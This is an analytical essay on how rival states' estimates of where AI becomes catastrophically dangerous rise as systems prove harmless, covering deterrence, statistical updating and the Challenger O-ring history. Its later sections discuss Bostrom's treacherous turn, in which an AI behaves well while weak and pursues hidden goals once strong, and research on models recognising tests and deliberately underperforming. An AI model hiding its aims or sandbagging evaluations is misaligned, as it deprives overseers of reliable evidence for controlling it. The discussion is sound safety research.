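# How estimates of the AI danger threshold rise as capable systems prove harmless, and how rival states come to differ

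## What a danger threshold is and why rival states' estimates of it matter

In February 2019 the American company OpenAI held back GPT-2, a language model (a program that writes text by predicting the next word), because it feared what malicious users might do with it (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Nine months later OpenAI released the model in full, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

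Similar sequences have followed with far more capable systems. Many people worried about advanced AI believe, in some form, that it becomes catastrophically dangerous somewhere above its current level. When AI reaches a level that people had feared and nothing terrible happens, they tend to conclude that the dangerous level is higher. The evidence may justify that conclusion, or people may be persuading themselves to ignore a real limit. This matters more when rival states, chiefly the United States and China, are building the technology, because a state's willingness to hold back depends partly on where it thinks the danger begins and partly on where it believes its rival thinks the danger begins.

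If AI capability is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, the *danger threshold* is the point at which the risk of catastrophe becomes unacceptable. Nobody knows where it is, and a *threshold estimate* is a person's, company's or state's belief about its position. For example, if the best systems are at 40 and a government puts the threshold at 60, its *margin*, the distance between the two, is 20 points. Two years later the best systems are at 55, no disaster has happened, and the government puts the threshold at 80. This rise in its estimate is *upward drift*. The estimate has risen more than capability has, so the margin has grown to 25 points. A rival government that watched the same two years puts the threshold at 65, so the *estimate gap* between the two governments is 15 points. With these estimates, when systems reach 70, one government will believe they are still 10 points below the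 threshold and the other will believe they are already 5 points above it.

Treating the danger threshold as a line simplifies a good deal. Capability is really many quantities, since a system can be superb at finding flaws in software and poor at long-range planning. Danger also has no sharp boundary. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines when an AI project would become threatening enough for a rival state to attack it. Delaney finds no definitive point, and calls even the usual candidate, the moment when AI begins to speed up AI research, "quite fuzzy and continuous". A threshold estimate is therefore more like a region than a number. The phrase "a state's estimate" is also a simplification, because it treats a state as a single decision-maker. Delaney does this for the United States and China, while granting that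 private companies make many of the key choices in America.

### Safeguards, beliefs and accepted risk

A government may raise the capability level at which it would stop AI development without having changed its mind about the danger. The real probability of catastrophe, *p*(*c*, *s*), depends on the systems' capability *c* and the safeguards *s* around them. The government will accept a probability no higher than *a*, so the true danger threshold is the lowest *c* at which *p*(*c*, *s*) exceeds *a*. Since nobody can observe *p*, the government relies on a belief about it, and its threshold estimate is the lowest *c* at which the believed probability exceeds *a*. That estimate can rise because safeguards improve, because the government's belief about *p* changes, or because it accepts a higher *a*.

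Better safeguards raise the true threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that AI companies' own rules let a model go ahead if its capabilities are below a set level or adequate safety measures are in place. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, then opened a model of the same class to the public in June 2026. The released model has a filter that hands certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a less capable system, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic could have considered the raw model just as dangerous in June as before. Risk engineers would then say that the inherent risk, before any protection, had stayed the same while the residual risk had fallen. The true threshold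 can also fall, for instance if malicious users become more numerous or society less prepared.

How much risk to accept is a choice. A government that sees a rival pulling ahead may decide to run a danger it would have refused a year earlier, even if its estimate of that danger hasn't changed. Some industries put a number on acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recounts that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly state capability levels instead, without giving the probability of harm they would accept. When a company raises such a level, outsiders often cannot tell whether it has changed its protections, its beliefs or the risk it will accept.

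Upward drift, in the strict sense, is only a change of belief after earlier capability levels have passed without disaster. Comparing two states' threshold estimates also requires holding accepted risk equal, because governments that agree on every fact but accept different amounts of risk would stop at different points.

Judging a system by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds relative to some baseline, makes the danger threshold even less clear. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that many organisations now do this, and that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is always the most recent release, each system in a long series can add very little risk and pass, while the total risk rises a lot. Developers can approve the whole series without ever stating or revising an estimate of where danger begins. OpenAI made a marginal comparison in 2019, when it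 justified releasing the largest GPT-2 partly on the grounds that readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the next-largest version.

### The catastrophe at issue

The main AI disaster considered here is *loss of control*, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the International AI Safety Report, systems must operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A model that its operators could steer only some of the time would arguably meet the European definition but fall well short of the other. Two governments could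 therefore place the threshold at different levels simply because they mean different events by "loss of control".

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that loss of control can be active, when AI systems undermine the measures meant to contain them, or passive, when people cede control. The passive route might have no dramatic moment, which would make the threshold easy to pass without noticing. Organisations would hand over one decision after another because their competitors had, until taking the decisions back was no longer practical.

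The same document, published in August 2026, finds that current systems use limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios. It treats this as evidence about components of a loss of control, not that the systems could cause a full one. According to Computer Weekly's summary, the International AI Safety Report had concluded in February that systems could not yet cause a full loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to say when or how they would become able to. Governments must therefore act on estimates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls their position an "evidence dilemma" because early measures may prove useless or harmful, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society exposed.

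### Restraint through shared fear

A state that expects to be ruined if it loses control of its AI has a reason to stay below the danger threshold even if no rival threatens it. *Shared-fear deterrence* is restraint that holds because each rival believes that crossing the threshold would endanger both of them.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the fullest argument that an AI system powerful enough to defeat a rival state would also endanger the state that built it. The paper concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, and starts from the premises of those who want the United States to race to build it. On those premises, racing makes sense only if ASI would overwhelm a great power's armed forces. But a system able to do that would be just as deadly to its builder if it escaped control. The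 paper adds that a decisive advantage requires capability to jump very fast, which is also when the risk of losing control is highest in theory, and that competition tempts each side to build ASI before its controls are ready. It takes no position on how likely loss of control is.

They conclude from this that rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each side most prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

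Whether a state prefers to race when its rival holds back depends on its estimate of the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 0 to a state, sole possession of a controlled superintelligence +10, and loss of control −100. If the state races while its rival holds back, and *q* is the chance that it loses control, its expected value is 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 10 − 110*q*. This is better than restraint only when *q* is below about 9 percent. A state that puts the chance at 20 percent expects −12 from racing and prefers to hold back. A state that puts it at 2 percent expects about +8 and races, even if it is sure its rival will hold back. Both states value the outcomes equally and differ only in their estimates of the danger at that level of capability.

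Critics doubt that fear restrains states in such a contest. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even if catastrophe is highly likely, because everyone shares the risk of extinction, only the winner collects the prize, and a state that holds back is certain to lose. A simple calculation supports this for the case where the rival is already racing. Suppose catastrophe is worth −100, defeat −50 and victory 10, and the rival's racing alone creates a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Holding back is then worth −60. Joining with even odds of winning is worth −36 if it leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged, and it remains the better choice unless it raises that chance above 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman also expect states to race when they think their rivals will. The two positions differ on whether a state can ever be confident that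 its rival has stopped, and Katzke and Futerman hope that mutual verification can provide that confidence.

They also assume that the states are rational and well informed about superintelligence. That assumption is harder to defend when the states' estimates of the danger threshold differ. Inspectors could confirm that a rival has paused for now, but a rival that sees little danger at the next level has little reason of its own to continue the pause.

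### Restraint through threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described another way to keep rivals in check, this time by force, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which neither nuclear power would attack because the other could still destroy it in return. But as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out, a state under MAIM sabotages a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds, rather than retaliating afterwards. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks on the computers that train a model to missile strikes on data centres.

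Delaney breaks the argument into three claims: that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that this expectation will lead it to sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. He gives the claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, so the chance that the scheme works as described is roughly one in four. The roles could be reversed, or Russia could take China's place.

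MAIM and shared-fear deterrence may restrain the same state at the same time, but they rely on different fears. Shared fear would not deter a government that was certain it could control a superintelligence, but that government could still stop because it expected attacks on its data centres. Two governments that could not sabotage each other could both hold back because they feared what they might build. The fears overlap in one of the reasons Delaney gives for China's alarm, which is that an American system might escape its makers and disempower both countries.

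Threshold estimates also matter to MAIM. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to their critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that states are likely to threaten projects "perceived as imminent threats to their survival". To perceive such a threat, a state must watch its rival closely, and AI Frontiers doubts that either the United States or China can do so well enough. The state must also judge what the progress it observes will lead to. Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that today's language models will ever scale up to superintelligence. A government that shared this scepticism might track every American training run accurately and still see nothing worth attacking.

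### Agreeing on what the danger is

Experts disagree about the future of AI, which gives states plenty of room to disagree too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts public statements by the outcome the speaker expects. The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, probably fatally. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without upsetting the military balance or threatening humanity's survival.

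The replacement doctrine implies that there is no threshold at which AI causes a catastrophe of that size. Amadori and colleagues find that the other two doctrines both accept that an uncontrolled superintelligence could outmanoeuvre any human effort to contain it, but disagree about whether a way to control it will arrive in time. That disagreement is about future safeguards, the *s* in the notation above. A person's doctrine also does not determine how much risk they will accept. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at between 10 and 25 percent, and his company builds some of the most capable AI systems.

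To show how such divergence could affect states, Amadori and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, in which he asks whether mutually assured destruction would have worked if decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of how much nuclear weapons could destroy. He thinks a lack of shared understanding about superintelligence is likely to be destabilising whether or not the people who expect it soon are right. After Hiroshima and the bomb tests that followed, neither Washington nor Moscow could seriously doubt what a warhead did to a city. Even a test that killed nobody showed both sides the weapon's full force. Nothing comparable has fixed the danger threshold for AI, and a powerful system that does no harm can be read as proof that the fear was misplaced or as luck that won't last.

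Deterrence based on shared fear can survive some disagreement. If one government puts the threshold at 65 and another at 70, both will hold back at 60. But if their estimates are 65 and 90, then over much of the range between them, one government sees an intolerable gamble while the other sees ordinary technological competition. Amadori and colleagues urge governments to build mechanisms for cooperation now rather than wait for agreement, which may come too late. Even then, each government would decide how much to give up for safety based on its own estimate of the threshold, which changes over time.

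Rising estimates are justified only if each harmless advance shows that danger lies further off. Whether it does affects what rival states should do when their estimates rise at different speeds. If the rise is justified, the state whose estimate has risen more slowly is wrong and would do well to catch up. If the rise is a mistake, the gap closes safely only when the state whose estimate rose faster lowers it.

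## What surviving a new capability level shows about where danger begins

When AI passes a level that a government had feared and no disaster follows, the government can stop treating that level as the point where danger begins, provided a disaster would have been apparent at once. Its beliefs about higher levels should still depend largely on what it believed about them before.

### How truncation works

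The simplest way for a government to learn from survival is *truncation*, which means ruling out every threshold below the level already passed and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This method assumes that catastrophe cannot happen below the danger threshold and happens immediately when capability crosses it. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) also models a sharp threshold, with zero loss below a critical level and a loss that can be arbitrarily large above it.

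Let *T* be the unknown threshold, and let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the government originally gave to a threshold at or below level *x*. Once AI has safely passed *x*, only the thresholds above *x* remain, and together they originally had a probability of 1 − *F*(*x*). If the next step takes capability from *x* to *x* + *d*, the chance that this step is fatal is

[*F*(*x* + *d*) − *F*(*x*)] / [1 − *F*(*x*)].

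Suppose a government rates AI capability from 0 to 100 and gives a 20 percent probability that the danger threshold lies below 40 and a 10 percent probability that it lies between 40 and 50. After AI safely passes 40, the chance that the threshold lies between 40 and 50 becomes 10/80, or 12.5 percent. The step to 50 now looks slightly more dangerous than it did at the start, because the probability once assigned to levels below 40 is now spread across the levels above it.

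The threshold estimate rises at the same time. If the government estimates the threshold as the average of the values it still considers possible, E[*T* | *T* > *x*], then removing the lowest values raises that average, unless the government had already given them no probability. A careful reasoner's estimate should therefore rise somewhat after a safe step.

When capability rises by a small amount, the estimate rises by that amount multiplied by *h* × *m*. Here *m* is the margin between the estimate and current capability, and *h* is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of capability that the threshold lies immediately ahead. If *h* × *m* is greater than 1, the estimate rises faster than capability and the margin widens. If it is less than 1, the margin narrows even though the estimate rises.

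### Three beliefs about one harmless record

In an example with a smaller scale, AI starts at 0 and has safely reached 4. Three people watched this happen. Each began with an average threshold estimate of 5, but they had different priors, meaning they spread their probability differently before seeing any evidence.

One of them thought the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. This uniform prior might suit someone who is sure that AI will be dangerous by the time it can do everything an AI researcher does, but has no idea how much sooner the danger starts. If level 4 proves harmless, the remaining range is 4 to 10, so the estimate rises from 5 to 7 and the margin shrinks from 5 to 3. The chance of disaster in the next unit step rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 6.

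Under an exponential prior, each further unit of capability is as risky as the one before. If the expected threshold is initially 5, the chance that it lies above *x* is *e*^(−*x*/5). Once capability has reached 4 without harm, the expected threshold rises to 9, but it is still 5 units away, and the next unit still carries an 18 percent risk.

The remaining person held a Lomax prior, a heavy-tailed distribution that puts a lot of probability on thresholds near 0 and some on extremely high ones. It might suit someone who suspects that AI is either dangerous almost from the start or hardly dangerous at all. With a shape of 2 and a scale of 5, the chance that the threshold lies above *x* is (5/(5 + *x*))². After level 4, the estimate is 13, the margin has grown from 5 to 9, and the risk of the next unit step has fallen from 31 percent to 19 percent.

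| Prior | Estimate after surviving 4 | Margin after surviving 4 | Risk of next unit step, from level 0 | From level 4 | From level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 10 | 7 | 3 | 10% | 17% | 50% |
| Exponential | 9 | 5 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Lomax | 13 | 9 | 31% | 19% | 14% |

All three estimates rose, but only one of the three people has reason to feel that danger is further away than before. Even for that person, a larger margin doesn't necessarily mean a safer next step. At level 4, the three priors give almost the same risk for the next step, and the prior with the largest margin gives the highest. This is possible because a few very distant possibilities can raise an average a lot without reducing the immediate risk. The beliefs differ clearly only later, around level 8.

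The same pattern appears if each person sets the threshold estimate by the risk they will accept instead of by an average. Someone who will accept at most a 10 percent chance of disaster could at first advance 1.0 units under the uniform prior, 0.53 under the exponential and 0.27 under the Lomax. Once they have survived level 4, they could advance another 0.60, 0.53 and 0.49. The permitted advance shrinks under the uniform prior, stays the same under the exponential and grows under the Lomax, though all these distances are much shorter than the average margins.

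The record so far cannot establish which prior is right about higher levels. Truncating a prior at level 4 multiplies the probability of every higher level by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. Someone who began undecided among the three priors would lean somewhat toward the uniform one after level 4, because survival had a 60 percent chance under it, compared with 45 percent under the exponential and 31 percent under the Lomax. But that preference reflects how much probability each prior placed below 4, and nobody has yet observed a higher level. Two governments with different priors can therefore reason correctly from the same harmless years and still arrive at different margins.

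Economists who study unknown thresholds often rule out by assumption the case in which the margin grows. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) assume that the hazard rate never falls as the level rises, which means that the margin can never grow. Because this is an assumption of their model, it is no evidence against a heavy-tailed threshold for AI, but it shows how much conclusions about the margin depend on what people assume before they look at the record. Survival alone is enough to raise the estimate of the threshold, but people need some further reason to think that the hazard falls as capability rises before they can conclude that the margin is growing.

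### Counting harmless generations

One such reason would be that every step tests the same underlying risk. Suppose someone believes that each unit of capability carries the same risk but doesn't know its size. Each safe step then makes a high risk less likely. If their uncertainty about the risk follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for unknown rates, their prior for the threshold is exactly a Lomax distribution. People learn about the safety of drugs and machines in much the same way, by counting trials that went well.

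Even on this favourable assumption, a short record proves little. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives an upper limit for the risk of a harmful event after *n* trials without one. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten harmless generations of AI, it is about 26 percent per generation. If each generation carried a 26 percent risk of disaster, a run of ten without one would still happen about 1 time in 20. Bringing the limit below 1 percent would take 299 harmless generations.

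Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession gives a single estimate of the risk instead of an upper limit. It assumes that every possible value of the risk was equally likely before the first trial. After *n* trials with no disaster, the chance of disaster on the next is then 1/(*n* + 2), or 1 in 12 after ten trials. The rule averages over all the risks that could have produced the record, while the 26 percent is the highest risk that the record leaves reasonably plausible.

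A small number of harmless trials can be informative when the risk is large. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that can cause irreversible hearing loss in up to 31 percent of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90 percent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 percent. Acceptable risks of catastrophe are far smaller. Without other evidence, it would take about 30,000 harmless trials to show that a risk is below 1 in 10,000, the British nuclear limit.

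The count also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a drug is claimed to have caused no harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients took part and for how long. AI developers face the same questions. If a model does something dangerous and nobody detects it, that generation enters the record as harmless.

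### Why successive systems are not repeated trials

Each new generation of AI differs from the last by design, most importantly in being more capable, whereas every patient in a drug trial receives the same drug. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models loss of control, assumes that danger rises with capability, on the view that stronger systems will more often have aims that nobody meant to give them and will be harder to contain. If so, ten harmless generations are single trials of ten different risks, most of them smaller than the risk of the eleventh, and they do not show that the eleventh will be safe.

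Truncation updates the threshold estimate better than counting harmless releases does, because only the highest capability level reached matters. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) models a person who draws down a resource that will collapse below some unknown level. The person learns more about that level only when reserves fall below their previous low. Economists have applied similar models to groundwater, lakes and the climate, and Florian Diekert has applied one to users of a shared resource who would all suffer if any of them crossed the threshold. Likewise, a hundred harmless AI releases at or below the highest capability level already reached would not change the estimate of the danger threshold.

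This may be too strict, since a new system usually has much in common with the old one. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) seek a middle course between counting old evidence in full and discarding it. They treat a safety record as evidence about a particular context, which includes the system itself, so a software update or retraining puts the record's value in doubt. The old record can still count if the assessor has some confidence that the new context is no worse.

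Their worked example is a self-driving car that has operated through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer, when bad conditions are rarer. The assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is at least as safe in the new season. Given that confidence, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios from the old season can replace about 120 from the new one. Each additional old scenario helps less. Once the car has completed 200 failure-free scenarios in the new season, the assessor is 84 percent confident that its failure rate is acceptably low. Adding 1,000 old scenarios raises that confidence to about 90 percent, close to the maximum the prior assumptions allow.

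The example is much more favourable to relying on past evidence than the case of AI, because the car stays the same and its surroundings become easier. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. With a more capable AI model, the dispute is over whether the new system is no worse than the old one. An assessor who is unsure of this should give the earlier record less weight than they would by counting one old scenario in eight.

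In aviation, a record of safe operation can justify growing confidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that test flights before certification might total only about 1,000, while an aircraft type may make 100 million or more flights over its life. No feasible test programme could support a prediction of safety over that many flights. But regulators can at first require confidence in only the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, they support confidence in a longer period with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar way to limit the early risk from self-driving cars while evidence builds up.

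A company that releases one AI model to a few users, then to more, could follow the same method. Evidence accumulates because the model stays the same and only the exposure grows. When the company replaces the model with a more capable one, part of that evidence no longer applies. How much still applies depends on how similar the two models are in the ways that matter for control.

### Whether survivors can learn from survival

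Some writers doubt that survival is evidence of safety when failure would have left nobody to notice it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who rely on the historical record systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes occur, because nobody can find their own species' extinction in their past. On this view, humanity's harmless record with AI would look the same whether the risk had been large or small.

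Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the argument. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it does not matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. He imagines a Martian who learns of Earth's history but whose own existence never depended on it. The Martian should treat Earth's long survival as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare, just as a long run of tails suggests that a coin seldom lands heads. Thomas maintains that a person on Earth should reach the same conclusion.

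Truncation needs correcting only if he is wrong, and then only for disasters that leave no survivors. People would remember a loss of control that ruined a country or forced a worldwide shutdown of computers, so the absence of such an event from the record is ordinary evidence about where danger begins.

### When disaster follows after a delay

Truncation rules out a capability level as the danger threshold as soon as AI passes it without disaster. This is premature if the consequences take time to appear. For example, people who had passively lost control of AI might not find out until the next crisis.

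Liski and Salanié's model, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, deals with this problem. A planner raises some quantity, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere or infections in a population, without knowing the level that would trigger a catastrophe. Once the quantity crosses that level, the catastrophe is inevitable but arrives only after a random delay. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice, who is in trouble from the first crack but falls in only when the ice gives way. The planner cannot detect when the quantity crosses the level and observes only the catastrophe itself.

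At any moment, therefore, a disaster may already be on its way. Liski and Salanié use the term *legacy of the past* for the probability that an earlier step has triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet happened. Each step beyond what has been tried raises this probability, and each month without a catastrophe lowers it. The legacy can take any value between the two extremes used in earlier models, in which either survival proves that the threshold has not been crossed or the catastrophe is certain to come.

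For a single step, the calculation is short. Let *q* be the chance that the step triggered a disaster, and suppose the delay is exponential with an average of *μ* years, so that a triggered disaster is equally likely to strike in any given month if it hasn't struck already. After *t* quiet years the legacy is

*q* *e*^(−*t*/*μ*) / (1 − *q* + *q* *e*^(−*t*/*μ*)).

With a 20 percent chance of triggering and an average delay of two years, the legacy falls only to 16 percent after six months without harm, to 8 percent after two years, and to 2 percent after five. Truncation would have set it to zero from the first day.

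A record of harmless releases is weaker evidence of safety when the releases come quickly. Suppose a developer takes four steps to new capability levels, six months apart, each with a 20 percent chance of triggering disaster if none of the earlier steps has done so. If two years pass without incident, there is still about a 43 percent chance that a disaster is already on its way. If the same four steps come two years apart and all eight years are quiet, that chance is 14 percent. Each step is just as likely to trigger disaster on the slower schedule, but a triggered disaster has more time to show itself before the developer moves on.

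Moving slowly adds risk when danger also depends on time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the hazard of gaining capability from the hazard of having a model of a given capability in the world, which accumulates each month. If this second hazard is 1 percent a month, the chance of catastrophe over a year is 11 percent. A developer who replaces the model after three months would see no disaster about 97 times in 100, and so would learn little about how dangerous that level was. But spreading the same progress over more months prolongs exposure to the monthly hazard, which is worthwhile only if people use the time to improve their safeguards or if the information gained is valuable enough.

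In Liski and Salanié's model, the best response to a large legacy depends on whether retreat would reduce the damage. If it would, the planner should cut back sharply, wait, and return to the earlier level as time passes without a disaster and a pending one becomes less likely. If retreat would help little, the best policy is fatalistic, and a planner who thinks disaster is probably coming should push further ahead and enjoy the benefits while they last. They suggest that such beliefs could explain why Sweden kept its society relatively open early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when its state epidemiologist thought the virus essentially uncontainable, while Finland and Norway imposed stricter limits. For AI, the corresponding question is whether withdrawing systems would still limit the harm after people had begun to lose control of them.

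The steady decline of the legacy also depends on the form of the delay. Liski and Salanié choose an exponential delay to keep the mathematics manageable. If a disaster needed at least three years to develop, observers would learn nothing from the first three quiet years. If the disaster could happen only after further progress made it possible, the legacy would not decline at all.

### The treacherous turn

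The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases an argument on that last possibility. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines decades in which AI runs more and more cars, robots and weapons. Investigators blame the accidents that occur on systems that were not clever enough. Better systems crash less and hit fewer bystanders, so people infer that smarter AI is safer AI. By the time researchers are close to a general machine intelligence, events have repeatedly proved the alarmists wrong. The new system behaves well in a sealed test environment, and better as its intelligence grows, and the researchers then release it, with fatal results.

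Bostrom explains that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls the change a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its own goals once it is too strong to stop. The AI may hide its intentions until then, but it need not. Bostrom also describes a system whose goal is to please its sponsor. While it is weak, it can do this only by being helpful and making money, so it behaves well and means no harm. Later it becomes able to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the same goal more reliably. Its earlier good behaviour was honest and would not have revealed the problem, however long it lasted.

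The argument undermines tests as well as track records. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser 2021) quotes Bostrom's point that behaving nicely in confinement makes sense "for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike". A test is informative only if safe and unsafe systems tend to give different results. Suppose a developer thinks a new system is 70 percent likely to be safe, 20 percent likely to be unsafe and bad at hiding it, and 10 percent likely to be unsafe and good at hiding it. An unsafe system that is bad at hiding it passes each test half the time, and the other two kinds always pass. After ten passes, the developer can practically rule out an unsafe system that is bad at hiding it. The chance that the system is safe rises to 87.5 percent, but the chance that it is unsafe and good at hiding it also rises, to 12.5 percent. Further passes leave both figures almost unchanged.

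Many people think that behaviour carries over from one generation of models to the next better than Bostrom's story allows. Today's language models are already fairly general and mostly do what people ask. The early ones were clearly too weak to be carrying out a long-term plot, so their good behaviour was genuine. Developers build successive models by broadly similar methods, training them on human writing and then rewarding the conduct people want, so if a method worked at one level, there is some reason to expect it to work at the next.

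Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who disagreed with much of Bostrom's book, expected a badly motivated system to give itself away before it could turn against its makers. Deception is difficult, so a system would presumably try it clumsily before it could do it well, and its makers would have a chance to notice. The dispute is then largely about how long this clumsy stage lasts and how obvious the failures would be. If it lasts for several generations of systems, a record with no clumsy attempts at deception is real evidence of safety, provided that people were looking hard for them. If a system can pass through the stage in a few weeks of training, the record may contain no warning.

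In the calculation above, watching the AI raised the developer's confidence from 70 percent to 87.5 percent. This suggests that some critics overstate the problem when they object that Bostrom's reasoning would let people dismiss any good behaviour as a possible trick, and so learn nothing about an AI by watching it. Raising confidence further requires another kind of evidence, such as an inspection of the system's internal workings or a proof about its design.

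The replies are strongest against the version of the argument in which AI has been plotting all along. They are weaker against Bostrom's example of the sponsor, where the system behaves differently because new actions have become possible. Good behaviour by a model that could not have seized power is weak evidence about a model that could, even if neither is deceptive.

### Models that can recognise a test

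A system that hides its aims during tests must be able to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability directly by giving 12 language models 746 transcripts, some from safety and capability tests and others from real use, and asking which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest in its family.

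A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice tests unprompted or act differently in them. Li and colleagues measured only recognition when asked, and they regard their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice by themselves. That limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The transcripts of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

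There is some evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals that represent a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour on safety-related tasks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones in their internal activity. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

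A clean test result is less informative when a model can recognise tests, because an unsafe model with that ability is more likely to pass. This is less of a problem with records from real use, though ordinary users seldom give a model the chance to do anything catastrophic. The ability to recognise tests does not establish that any model is concealing dangerous aims.

Test awareness can also distort measurements of capability. Li and colleagues note that a model may deliberately underperform when it recognises a capability test. Its developers would then underestimate its capability, and a government relying on their figures could overestimate its safety margin even if its estimate of the danger threshold were accurate.

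## How organisations relax safety lines after repeated success

When evidence suggests that one of their safety rules has been broken, organisations usually decide in a meeting whether to carry on, and seldom calculate a new threshold estimate. The best-documented case of such decisions ending badly is the loss of the American space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) popularised the term *normalization of deviance* for the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that behaviour that looks deviant to outsiders can become acceptable to insiders.

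### The O-ring record

Two solid-fuel boosters, built by the contractor Morton Thiokol, lifted each shuttle off the ground. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. A pressure test in 1977 had shown that the joints opened slightly under load when they should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, but NASA kept the design.

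Gas first eroded an O-ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion of a primary ring between two booster segments on any flight before *Challenger*, yet NASA's readiness review for the next launch did not consider it. In December 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center conceded that the backup ring might not seal once pressure had built up, and reclassified the joint as one whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. A NASA official waived the requirement for a backup the following March, a week before a launch. Managers went on assuming that the backup ring would nearly always work.

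In February 1984 O-rings in two joints eroded on one flight, and this time NASA reviewed the problem. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. Relying on that margin of about 5 percent, NASA's top-level review approved the next launch, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The original standard had allowed no contact between the rings and hot gas, but NASA now allowed any damage smaller than a calculated maximum.

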